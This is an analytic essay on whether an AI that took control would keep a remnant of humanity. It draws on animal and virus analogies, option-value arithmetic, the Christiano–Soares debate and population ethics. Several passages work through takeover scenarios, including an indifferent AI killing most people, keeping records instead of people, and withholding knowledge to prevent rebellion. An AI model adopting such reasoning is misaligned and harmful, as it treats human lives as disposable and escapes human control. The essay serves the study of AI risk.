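An AI that studied humans to learn how intelligence evolves would want them unaltered. Each generation in captivity could make them less typical of the species that evolved naturally. To prevent this, the AI would have to imitate natural conditions and avoid choosing who has children, which would mean giving people a good deal of freedom. But it could also make detailed records before it interfered, and captivity wouldn't change those. For other research, altered people might be just as good or better. Biologists who study how limbs regrow use laboratory axolotls, even though these differ from wild ones.

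An AI that kept humans for unknown future uses would also have a reason not to alter them, or at least not all of them. A breeder who selects for one trait can lose others by accident, and the AI wouldn't know which traits it would need. People kept as a backup would also need their initiative. If the AI wanted to impress observers with its good conduct, altering people to seem content would look like faking the evidence.

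An AI that kept people for work, company or approval would have reason to alter them, because it could design them to be better at the job and less trouble to keep. Most of these uses also require large numbers, whereas records or a few thousand people would be enough for many of the uses that need unaltered humans. An AI with both sorts of use might therefore keep billions of altered, humanlike creatures and only a remnant of people like those alive today. People have done something similar with wheat. Farmers grow improved varieties on millions of hectares, while seed banks store small samples of old varieties and wild relatives in case breeders need them.

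The AI would have a reason to keep many unaltered people if it was curious about how a whole civilisation develops, or if it expected to meet others who would judge it by how it had treated its makers.

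## What happens when the usefulness ends?

Most reasons an AI might have for keeping humans could stop applying. It might finish studying them, build machines that do their jobs better, or conclude that there are no aliens to impress. The things people keep for their usefulness can also stop being needed. Tractors replaced draught horses, a synthetic test is starting to replace the blood of horseshoe crabs, and smallpox researchers have been arguing since the 1980s about whether they still need the virus.

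### Horses after the tractor

In the early twentieth century, Americans relied on horses and mules to plough fields and haul goods. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, puts the peak at about 26.5 million animals in 1915. Farmers then replaced them with tractors, and hauliers replaced them with lorries. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, when they outnumbered the remaining 4.1 million horses and mules.

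The decline in farm horses and mules sped up over time. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that farms lost 44 per cent of them between 1920 and 1940, 46 per cent of the rest by 1950, and 57 per cent of what remained by 1958. A tractor was faster, and for some jobs it halved a farmer's operating expenses. Horses and mules lasted longest on small southern farms that grew too little cotton or tobacco to pay for a tractor, but even there they had little to do. Of the farms that still worked their animals in 1956, about two-thirds did so on fewer than ten days a year.

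When one use for an animal ends, people can put it to a worse one. A horse whose work no longer covered the cost of its feed still had value as meat. In 1940, slaughterhouses turned 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms into animal food, mostly for cats and dogs. From 1948 to 1958, the average was about 40 per cent.

Horse numbers later recovered because Americans took up riding for pleasure. The size of the recovery is hard to measure because farm censuses miss horses that people keep on a few acres at the edge of town. *Equine 2005 Part II* (2007), from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), estimated that the department's own census was counting only 50 to 60 per cent of all horses and related animals. The table combines USDA farm counts, including those from the *2022 Census of Agriculture*, with broader estimates from the horse industry, some from US Equestrian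 and American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*.

| Year | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | Horses and mules |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | Horses and mules on farms |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | Horses and mules |
| 1974 | 1.6 million | Horses and ponies on farms |
| 2002 | 3.6 million | Horses and ponies on farms |
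| 2003 | 9.2 million | All horses |
| 2017 | 7.2 million | All horses |
| 2022 | 2.4 million | Horses and ponies on farms |
| 2023 | 6.6 million | All horses |

The recovery seems to have reversed. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) found that registrations in the main American breeds had fallen by 55 per cent since 2001. Even so, the country still has about a quarter as many horses as it did at the peak. If humanity shrank in the same proportion, two billion people would be left, far more than a small remnant.

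The horses that remain are there because some humans enjoy having them around, as Soares pointed out in his essay on why an indifferent AI would kill people. The American Horse Council Foundation thinks no other livestock has moved from work to leisure as horses have, and gives much of the credit to "how horses tug at the human heart". Mules did much worse, presumably because fewer people wanted one for pleasure. American farms had 5.7 million mules in 1925. By 1982 they had 27,430 mules, donkeys and burros combined, less than 0.5% of the 1925 number of mules, though the combined number has since risen to about 258,000.

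The new uses also required different horses. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s, when the number of working horses was falling, and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s. People preserved the horse as a species out of affection and for sport, but this did little for the draught horses alive when the tractor arrived.

Wild horses are a harder test, because they do no work and hardly anyone rides them. A 1971 law protects them on federal land in the American West. According to Kilby, the government caps each herd at a size large enough for a healthy gene pool and small enough to prevent overgrazing. In 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on this land, 4,000 more than the government wanted. Another 26,000 lived in holding facilities, which took up half the programme's budget. The government used to care for horses that nobody would adopt until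 they died, but in December 2004 Congress allowed it to save money by selling them without restrictions. Public concern has preserved these herds for decades even though people have no use for them, but it has not been strong enough to let the herds grow or to guarantee each animal a home.

### Horseshoe crabs and a synthetic substitute

The blood of horseshoe crabs clots when it touches endotoxins, fragments of bacteria that can cause fever or fatal shock in a person's bloodstream. Since the 1970s, drug companies have used an extract of the crabs' blood cells to check injections, vaccines and implants for contamination. Laboratories catch the crabs, drain some of their blood and release them. Bio.News cites an estimate that as many as 30 per cent of the crabs caught for this purpose in the United States die.

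Medical use has given the crabs some protection from other people. South Carolina has banned fishing for them since 1991 except for medicine and research. In the late 1990s, fishermen elsewhere on the Atlantic coast were killing more than two million a year to use as bait for eels and whelks, until the states agreed on quotas. But much of the pressure for quotas came from people worried about the red knot, a shorebird that eats the crabs' eggs on its migration. The quotas also exempt the medical companies. Officials said they would consider restrictions if bleeding killed more than 57,500 crabs a year. It has killed more than that in most years since 2007, but officials have issued handling guidelines instead of a limit. Because the companies need a large supply of crabs, they have reason both to protect the population and to oppose limits on their own catch.

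A substitute has existed since the 1990s, when scientists in Singapore learned to manufacture factor C, the protein in crab blood that reacts to endotoxins, without using crabs. Bio.News reports that the synthetic version works at least as well and costs less. The drug company Eli Lilly has used it since 2016, according to the Humane Society, but most of the industry was slow to follow because its approved procedures relied on crab blood.

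The rules now largely accommodate synthetic tests. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, announced a chapter on them in USP's *Chapter for endotoxin testing using non-animal derived reagents published for early adoption* (2024), and the chapter became official in May 2025. bioMérieux's *USP Updates Chapter 〈1085〉* describes a further revision, due to take effect in February 2026, that recognizes synthetic tests more clearly in the general guidelines. However, the microbiologist Jillian Miller (2026), in *Looking Back At USP &lt;86&gt;*, notes that the older test remains an acceptable alternative, so companies may switch but don't have to.

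Bleeding fewer crabs would save many of them. It would also leave fewer companies with a financial interest in a large crab population, while bait fishing and the loss of spawning beaches continued. The crabs could probably survive without being useful to people, because they feed themselves and people want relatively little of their habitat. Humans also feed themselves, but they grow their food on land that an AI might want, and the AI would not have to wait for a regulator to approve a substitute for them.

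### The smallpox virus

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, so nobody keeps the virus for its own sake. After a worldwide vaccination campaign, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them to two official stores, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a research centre in Siberia. Together the stores hold several hundred samples.

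WHO's advisers recommended in 1986 that the two laboratories destroy these as well. The first deadline was the end of 1993, which WHO postponed to 1995, then 1999, then 2002. Its member states have not set a date since, though they still agree in principle that the virus should be destroyed.

Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus argue that researchers need live samples to develop drugs, vaccines and tests in case the disease comes back, which it might do from a secret or forgotten stock. In 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found six old vials of the virus. Opponents fear an accident at one of the official stores. They also think the research has achieved most of its aims, since American regulators approved one smallpox drug in 2018 and another in 2021.

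Destroying the samples would also be less final than it used to be. Scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. This weakens both the case for keeping the samples, since researchers could make more, and the case for destroying them, since a terrorist might be able to as well.

Smallpox fits the critic's prediction better than any of the animals do. Its keepers consider it dangerous and possibly useful, and they have got everything they want from it without anyone catching it. The human equivalent would be a freezer of embryos or a file of genomes, which is even less than a reserve. But the virus has survived for more than thirty years after its first deadline for destruction. Keeping it takes few resources, and two rival governments and a large committee find it easier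 to postpone a decision than to make one, whereas a single AI would have no committee to delay it.

### When is it worth waiting?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why postponing an irreversible decision can be rational. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be undeveloped. If people preserve a valley this year, they can still build on it next year, but they can't easily undo the damage once they build. Anyone who expects to learn more about the valley's value should therefore be more reluctant to build than a simple comparison of average gains and losses would suggest.

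The same reasoning applies to an AI deciding whether to keep a group of humans for another century. Suppose their upkeep is 1 unit per century, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will be worth 150 units in the century after this one. If the AI will find out by then whether they are useful, it can pay for the second century only if they are. Keeping them now is then worth, on average,

−1 + 0.01 × (150 − 1) = 0.49

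If it will know no more than it does today, it has to pay for both centuries to get the same 1 per cent chance:

−1 + (0.01 × 150 − 1) = −0.5

The odds and the upkeep are the same in both cases, but the AI keeps the humans only if it expects to learn something. Once it has learned that they have no use, it has no reason to keep them for another century.

Killing them must also be hard to reverse. If the AI could rebuild a human population from its records for 20 units, keeping people alive would have a 1 per cent chance of saving it 20 units, or 0.2 units on average. That is less than a century's upkeep, so it would keep the records and kill the people.

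In 2023, James Miller and three colleagues wrote a letter to future AIs that appealed to option value. One reader replied as an AI that doesn't care about people. The reader argued that such an AI would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure whether they could help it, since this would take few resources. But working out its strategy would be its highest priority, and it would eventually be able to think of everything that mattered. A superintelligence might reach that point very soon. Its uncertainty would not protect humans for long unless they really were useful.

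Thinking alone can't settle every question, though. An AI may not learn whether there are aliens within reach, or what they want, until they turn up, which could take hundreds of millions of years. Miller and his colleagues add that an AI might be mistaken about its own goals, because training can produce goals that nobody intended, and that it might one day discover a universal morality that required it to protect living things. A superintelligence could probably settle the question about its goals by examining itself, but the question about morality might stay open much longer.

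An open question protects humans only if the answer could make them useful to the AI. In each century, the chance of finding that use, multiplied by its value, has to exceed the upkeep. The upkeep for a few thousand people or a store of frozen embryos might be so low that the AI could keep waiting almost indefinitely. It would stop waiting sooner if it were maintaining billions of people.

Miller and his colleagues also ask the AI to give people a few more centuries to look for ways to be useful, perhaps by building machines to help with the search. Granting this would take few of the AI's resources, but a superintelligence could do the search itself.

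### A good life for people with no use

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov is more hopeful about what would happen once humans had no use left. Animals on factory farms suffer because farmers want something from them, and conquered peoples have often suffered for the same reason. A mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans, so it would not have that motive to treat them badly.

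Once humans stopped being useful, the AI would lose one reason to treat them cruelly, but it would also lose that reason to keep them alive. Nesov accepts this, and says the argument for their protection depends on the AI caring at least slightly about humanity. He compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would probably not want to die out or suffer if they could prevent it safely and with almost no effort.

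Nesov thinks an AI that cared only slightly about humans could still give them a very good life. In the long run, a superintelligence is limited by matter and energy, not skill. Once it had set aside some resources for humanity, it could make life as good as those resources allowed with little further effort. About four billion galaxies are within reach, so even a tiny share could be enormous by human standards. The AIs would still keep nearly everything, and humans could never grow to be their equals. Whether that loss of control would itself be a catastrophe is a separate question.

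The danger is greatest early on. One commenter pointed out that an AI in a hurry might convert the biosphere into computers before it had any convenient way to save people. Nesov agreed that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first human society. Nobody alive today would be part of the restarted humanity unless the AI had scanned them first.

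Another commenter borrowed Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving the Earth enough sunlight would be like a billionaire giving up a couple of dollars, yet billionaires don't send everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that billionaires face far more worthy causes than they can afford to fund, whereas humanity is a single conspicuous cause that a superintelligence could easily support. This is a good answer if the AI sees humanity as special. If it sees humans as one of countless things it might preserve, they would have to compete with the rest for its resources.

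### How likely is slight care?

Christiano and Soares debated this in 2023 under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano focused on a narrow kind of kindness, the willingness to spend some resources on giving weak existing creatures what they want. He thought humans would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to it. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Their confidence surprised him because humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed.

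He also argued that intelligent minds tend to have a jumble of preferences, and that only a trillionth of an AI's preferences would need to be kind. A preference that weak would rarely affect what the AI did, so training would be unlikely to remove it. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for treating people well.

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of evolution and history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. He concluded that an AI was very unlikely to go through anything similar. But Christiano thought that if so many separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have their own reasons to be kind. He conceded that an AI would lose its kindness if it was trained for long enough in conditions where being kind was a serious handicap.

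Soares replied that an AI could care about weak creatures' preferences in many ways, most of which would not go well for humans. It might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but not if he could spend the money on helping them learn the meaning of friendship instead. An AI with a tiny concern for humans might similarly prefer to spend its resources on something close to humans that it liked better.

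Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. People trying to help a creature usually try something else when they see that it hates what they are doing, and they often respect its independence. An AI would not need a perfect theory of what humans want in order to realise that they don't want to die. Soares partly conceded the point. He became more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them to suit its tastes, and thought the chance of this was at least one in a thousand.

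Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were debating, suggested that an AI that thought about its values for long enough might see no reason to favour existing humans over better creatures it could make. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect, and saw this as a disagreement about human nature as much as about AI. Another commenter said they cared enough about chickens to spend a large share of their own money on ending factory farming, but would not mind at all if the future contained no chickens. An AI that cared about people in this way might give everyone alive a comfortable life and then let humanity die out.

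A further objection was that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty. Christiano agreed that it might want things for humans that they would hate. He denied only that it would be completely indifferent.

His argument is stronger on that narrow point, because ruling out even a trillionth takes a lot of confidence. But Soares is right that care can take forms its recipients wouldn't choose. People who love horses castrate most of the males and breed the others for speed or looks.

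Even welcome care might not last. Nesov thinks it would last indefinitely if AIs could keep their own values and their successors' values from drifting. In a later discussion of the debate, one reader worried that competition would gradually eliminate this care, since AIs that devoted no resources to humans would build more successors. This would be less likely if the AIs agreed early to stop competing, or if one of them got far ahead. A patient AI could also compete as ruthlessly as its rivals and be kind once it had won, but by then the people it wanted to help might exist only in records.

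## How much of what humans value would a remnant lose?

The axolotl may soon be extinct in the wild, but the species is safe because so many laboratories and pet owners keep it. Asking only whether a species is extinct misses most of what can happen to it. For a fuller measure, the Green Status of Species, the IUCN (2021) scores species from 0 to 100 per cent by how close they are to full recovery.

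Assessors start with the places where the species lived in about 1750. They divide this range into parts and assign the species one of four states in each part.

| State | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | No wild members live there |
| Present | 1 | Some live there, but they are at risk of dying out |
| Viable | 2 | They have a low risk of dying out |
| Functional | 3 | They are viable, play their usual part in nature and behave towards each other as the species normally does |

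The score is the species' total as a percentage of the highest total it could have:

score = 100 × total points / (3 × number of parts)

*A global indicator of species recovery* (Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) averaged the recovery scores of 165 species. The average fell from 64 per cent in 1950 to 45 per cent in 2020, with a plausible range of 36 to 55 per cent for 2020. Without conservation, it would have fallen to 30 per cent. The 165 species are not a representative sample, so these figures don't describe nature as a whole.

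Nobody uses the Green Status for humans, but its formula is easy to apply if each of the six inhabited continents counts as one part of the human range.

| Where people live | Score |
|---|---|
| Everywhere, as today | 100% |
| A viable reserve on every continent | 67% |
| A functional society on one continent | 17% |
| A viable reserve on one continent | 11% |
| The same reserve soon after the population collapsed | 6% |
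| Only in captivity | 0% |

A reserve of a few thousand people on one continent would get two points out of eighteen, or 11 per cent. The IUCN calls any species that scores above zero and up to 20 per cent "Critically Depleted". At first the reserve would get only one point, because the IUCN treats a species as threatened for about three generations after a crash, even if its numbers are now steady. Only wild individuals count, so captive humans whom an AI fed and bred would score zero, though people who supported themselves in a reserve might qualify as wild.

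The score barely depends on how many people survive. Six reserves of 2,000 people each would get 67 per cent, although only about one person in 670,000 would be left. The score also leaves out whether the survivors are happy and what happened to everyone else.

The score also doesn't show whether the population can grow. The IUCN measures this separately as recovery potential, which is how much the score could plausibly rise within 100 years. A group of 5,000 people growing by 3 per cent a year would number about 96,000 after a century, enough for a viable population on every continent. But a remnant is by definition not allowed to recover, so its score would not rise. Several of the philosophical arguments about extinction depend on whether the population can recover.

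### Languages, crafts and institutions

A population large enough to avoid serious inbreeding may still be too small to maintain much of human culture. Languages are perhaps the easiest part to maintain. Roughly half of the about 7,000 languages spoken today have fewer than 10,000 speakers, so a few thousand people could keep one language alive, and perhaps several.

A remnant of 5,000 people could not keep most of the world's languages. If an AI chose the people at random, a language would need about 160 million native speakers to have a hundred in the group, and only about half a dozen languages have that many. If the AI instead chose a hundred speakers of each of fifty languages, the group would still have less than 1 per cent of the world's languages. The fifty groups would probably intermarry, and within a few generations most children would grow up speaking whichever language was most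 useful.

A few thousand people can also run a government. The Falkland Islands have about 3,700 inhabitants, with an elected legislature, a hospital and a weekly newspaper. But teenagers who continue their education after sixteen usually go to Britain, and most manufactured goods come from abroad. The islanders can live as they do because a much larger population elsewhere runs the universities and factories they rely on. A remnant would have to get its advanced education and manufactured goods from the AI or do without them.

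Specialised work would suffer most. The US government's standard list contains 867 occupations. If half of a group of 5,000 people worked, there would be fewer than three workers per occupation, so a single accident could kill everyone in one.

Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated a population in which people invent tools and sometimes forget them, and which can divide into guilds that share no knowledge with each other. Once its knowledge had levelled off, a guild of 1,000 people always knew between 2,766 and 2,964 tools. A guild of 100 knew between 306 and 395, and a guild of ten sometimes lost everything it knew.

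Dividing a population into ten guilds increased its total number of tools only if it had more than 813 people. A population with guilds also lost more tools when it shrank. As the population fluctuated between 600 and 1,000 people, the total varied between 1,520 and 3,580 tools with ten guilds, and between 2,140 and 2,850 when everyone learned the same things.

These thresholds depend on numbers the researchers chose for the model, but real societies follow the same general pattern. In data on 900 societies, Ben-Oren and colleagues found that larger ones tended to have more specialised crafts. A remnant of 5,000 could probably support ten or twenty trades of a few hundred people each, but not 867.

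### Did Tasmanians lose skills?

The best-known example of a small population losing skills comes from Tasmania, though researchers disagree about whether the population's size was the cause. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived, which is close to the number of people the critic expects an AI to keep. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

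At one site in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared, and so had fish bones, although the surrounding sea was full of fish.

Henrich explains these losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that one of them will surpass the original. The average skill changes in each generation by

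−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Otherwise the skill deteriorates until people give it up for something easier.

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, because he excludes children and because men and women did different work. If α is seven times β, a skill needs about 620 learners, so the Tasmanians could have maintained it. If α is eight times β, it needs about 1,670, so they would gradually have lost it.

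Because of the logarithm in the formula, the maximum α/β of the skills a population can maintain falls much more slowly than its size. With 800 learners, the maximum is 7.3. If the same fraction of today's eight billion people could all learn from each other, it would be 21.8. If α/β is a fair measure of difficulty, humanity could therefore shrink to a two-millionth of its size and still maintain skills a third as difficult as the hardest it can manage now.

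In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They point out that the model's effect disappears if children learn only from a parent or copy whatever most people do, and anthropologists often find that parents are the main teachers. Bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easier to make than the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians still made later. Tasmanians may never have had the other things they supposedly lost. Of eight studies that considered population size together with another possible cause, only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

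Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people often learn from their parents first and then copy someone more successful. They also argued that a census of a small group can miss some of the people it learns from, because a group in regular contact with its neighbours can draw on their knowledge too. They said that several laboratory experiments support the model.

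Other studies have not settled the matter. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had groups of different sizes improve a paper plane over several "generations" of participants, and the smaller groups improved it most. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size matters much less if complexity is defined differently. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups, although Collard is one of the critics of Henrich's model. Derex's encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* (2026) still uses Tasmania as its example of cultural loss.

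Population size therefore seems to matter in some circumstances, but a group of 5,000 would not necessarily forget how to make complicated things. Isolation may be a greater danger. In the early nineteenth century, an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors, a few hundred at most, stopped making kayaks and bows. They relearned these skills in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island joined them. If a remnant were the only humans left, it would have no neighbours to learn from.

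A people with few tools can still have a rich culture. The Tasmanians had few tools, but Vaesen and colleagues describe their creation stories, funeral rites and many songs and dances. A remnant that lost most modern technology could still have much of what people value in daily life.

### Would records replace a large society?

Unlike the Tasmanians, who had no writing, a remnant might have every book and film that exists today. A potter could watch the best potters ever filmed, even if only three potters were still alive. In Henrich's model, good recordings would reduce the losses from copying and keep the best examples available. People could also use them to relearn a forgotten skill without help from neighbours.

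Records are useful only to people who can understand them. Egyptian hieroglyphs remained visible on temple walls, but for about 1,400 years nobody could read them. An AI could translate anything for its humans, but they would then know only what it chose to translate. If it feared a rebellion, it would probably withhold anything about making computer chips, and perhaps the history of how humans had lost control.

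Some activities also need many people, however good the instructions are. A symphony orchestra has about 90 players, nearly 2 per cent of a population of 5,000, and it would also need instrument makers and an audience. The remnant could listen to recordings of every symphony, but would probably perform very few of them and might never produce another composer like Beethoven.

### The people who die

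Some philosophers think human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it caused. On this view, killing all but 5,000 of eight billion people would be nearly as bad as killing everyone, since it would cause 99.99994 per cent as many deaths. The survivors would also have to live with the loss of almost everyone they knew.

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that people have a duty to make others happy, but no duty to create more happy people. On this view, if humanity shrank over several centuries because people freely chose to have fewer children, neither a remnant nor extinction need be bad. An AI that sterilised people against their will would seriously wrong them, but not the children they never had.

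### Total and average well-being

The total view ranks outcomes by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so missing births matter a great deal. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come if the population stayed about the same for ten million years and people lived to 100. A remnant of 5,000 that lasted as long would produce 500 million people, a millionth as many. If their lives were equally good, permanently reducing humanity to this remnant would lose 99.9999 per cent as much well-being as extinction, and an even higher percentage if humanity would otherwise have settled other planets.

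However, the total view doesn't require the well-being to be human. If the AIs that replaced people were conscious and happy, their lives could make up for the loss, whether they kept a few humans or none.

On the average view, well-being per person is what matters. A more defensible version averages over everyone who ever lives, including people who were killed. If only the people alive at a given time counted, killing everyone less happy than average would be an improvement, which is hard to accept.

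About 117 billion people have been born so far. A remnant of 5,000 that lasted for a million years would add only about 62 million if each person lived to 80, fewer than are born in six months today. These people would barely change the average unless their lives were extraordinarily good or bad, so on this version of the average view, a remnant would be about as bad as extinction. A large and flourishing humanity could raise the average much more, because its members would eventually outnumber everyone who had lived before.

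### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history might depend on the surviving 1 per cent.

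A few thousand survivors would avoid the worst of that loss only if they could recover, as Parfit's comparison assumes survivors can. One per cent of today's population is 80 million people, and if they increased by 1 per cent a year, there would be eight billion again in about 460 years. A group of 5,000 could do this almost as quickly by growing at 3 per cent a year, so the main obstacle to recovery is the keeper's refusal to let the remnant grow, rather than its small size. If that never changed, nearly all of the future Parfit cared about would be gone, and the result would be much closer to his third outcome than to his second.

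Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a similar comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people. As Parfit predicted, most did not think extinction was uniquely bad. But most did when asked to suppose that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. If extinction is so much worse because it prevents such a future, people who share this judgement should also be alarmed by a remnant that can never have one.

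The comparison changes if a remnant might one day go free. Suppose a full recovery is worth 1 and a permanent remnant is worth a millionth, as in Sagan's example. A 1 per cent chance of recovery then makes a remnant about 10,000 times as valuable as one with no chance of recovery. By Parfit's reasoning, a remnant with that chance is clearly better than extinction, even though 99 per cent of the value is still lost on average.

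### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. His examples include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature. A human reserve sounds like this kind of stagnation, and Bostrom's reasons for worrying about extinction apply to it almost as strongly.

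A superintelligent AI made on Earth would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so if it became technologically mature while its humans stayed in a reserve, this would not be stagnation under Bostrom's definition. It could still be a catastrophe, depending on what the AI did with its future. It would be one if the AI filled the galaxy with paperclips, but perhaps not if the AI built a civilisation full of joy and discovery, despite what it had done to humans.

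In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity can never recover, and a permanent dystopia. A remnant under permanent AI control could be either of the last two. Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and this figure would include such a remnant as well as extinction.

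Bostrom and Ord both focus mainly on whether the loss is permanent. If an AI released the remnant after 500 years, humanity would have suffered a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe, because it could still achieve most of its potential. A comfortable permanent reserve would be far better for the people inside than a miserable one, but it could still be an existential catastrophe. The same could be true of the pleasant but powerless future that Nesov expects.

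### Humanity as something worth preserving

Johann Frick (2017) argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* that humanity is valuable in itself, because of capacities such as language, moral understanding, art and science. He rejects the idea that humanity should continue because each additional happy life makes the world better. He thinks the right way to respond to humanity's value is to make sure that humanity carries on, and this reason doesn't depend on how many people there will be. Similarly, someone who values tigers may want the species to survive without wanting the largest possible number of tigers.

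On this view, a remnant is clearly better than extinction. Five thousand people could speak, argue about right and wrong, write poems and investigate the world, and their descendants could do so for as long as the remnant lasted. But changing what humans are like would threaten the value Frick describes. If an AI bred humans who were content to sit still and approve of everything, its reserve might contain billions of people but very little of what he wants to preserve.

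Someone can agree with Frick that a remnant would preserve the value of humanity and still think that the deaths of eight billion people matter much more. His view is also little help in judging how bad it would be for humanity to survive with its capacities intact but few chances to use them. For example, an astronomer in a reserve without telescopes could still understand the stars but would discover much less about them.

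### What present projects need from the future

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine living a full life but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of them would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers might see little point in seeking a cure that would come too late to be used. Even people writing novels or reforming a school might feel that their work had lost its purpose. Scheffler expects a similar reaction in a second example, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone is infertile. This suggests that people's interest in their own lives depends on others living after them, including people they will never meet.

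A remnant would provide some of those people. If you learned that a few thousand humans would live in a reserve after you died, you could still hope that somebody would read your novel. For projects like that, a remnant would be much better than extinction, although so few people would leave most books unread. A school reformer would have less to hope for if the AI ran the schools. A cancer researcher might find the work pointless because the AI could do it faster, but that could happen even if nobody died.

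Scheffler also thinks that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. His examples of what would disappear with humanity include singing, dancing, close friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Most of these need only a handful of people, so a free remnant could have them all, which is a reason to consider such a remnant clearly better than extinction. It would preserve much less of what mattered to people who were attached to a particular language, religion or city that nobody in the remnant had inherited.

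His argument also applies to the people in the remnant. Unlike the people in the infertility example, they could expect descendants, but those descendants might live exactly as they did. Spending years improving a garden might still seem worthwhile to them, but working to make humanity free again would seem worthwhile only if they had at least some hope that it was possible.

### When a remnant could be worse than extinction

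On the total view, a remnant would be worse than extinction if its members' lives were so bad that it would have been better for them never to be born. An AI might give people such lives without wanting them to suffer, as egg producers did when they kept hens in cramped cages to save money. If it kept a population of 5,000 this way for a million years, about 62 million people would live in misery. An AI that kept billions at a time would do far more harm, so in that case it would be better for the remnant to be as small as the critic predicts.

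The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar verdict even for much better lives. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because people who never exist avoid pain and are not deprived of pleasure. On his view, each new generation would be a further harm, so it would be better for the remnant to have no children and die out. He would not approve of an AI killing them, because he thinks existing people have an interest in continuing to live. Few philosophers accept his argument, but many accept that some lives are worse than never existing.

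A common reply is that extinction is final, while survivors have at least some chance of recovery. Keepers sometimes release the animals they hold. Przewalski's horse disappeared from the wild in the 1960s, and its captive population descended from about a dozen wild-caught founders. Conservationists later returned horses to Mongolia, where hundreds now live free.

Suppose that the lives of a captive remnant were as bad as free people's lives would be good, and that a recovered humanity would be a million times larger than the remnant. On the total view, the remnant would then be better than extinction if its chance of recovery were greater than about one in a million. Humanity could recover if the AI changed its goals or broke down, or if a more powerful civilisation arrived and freed the people.

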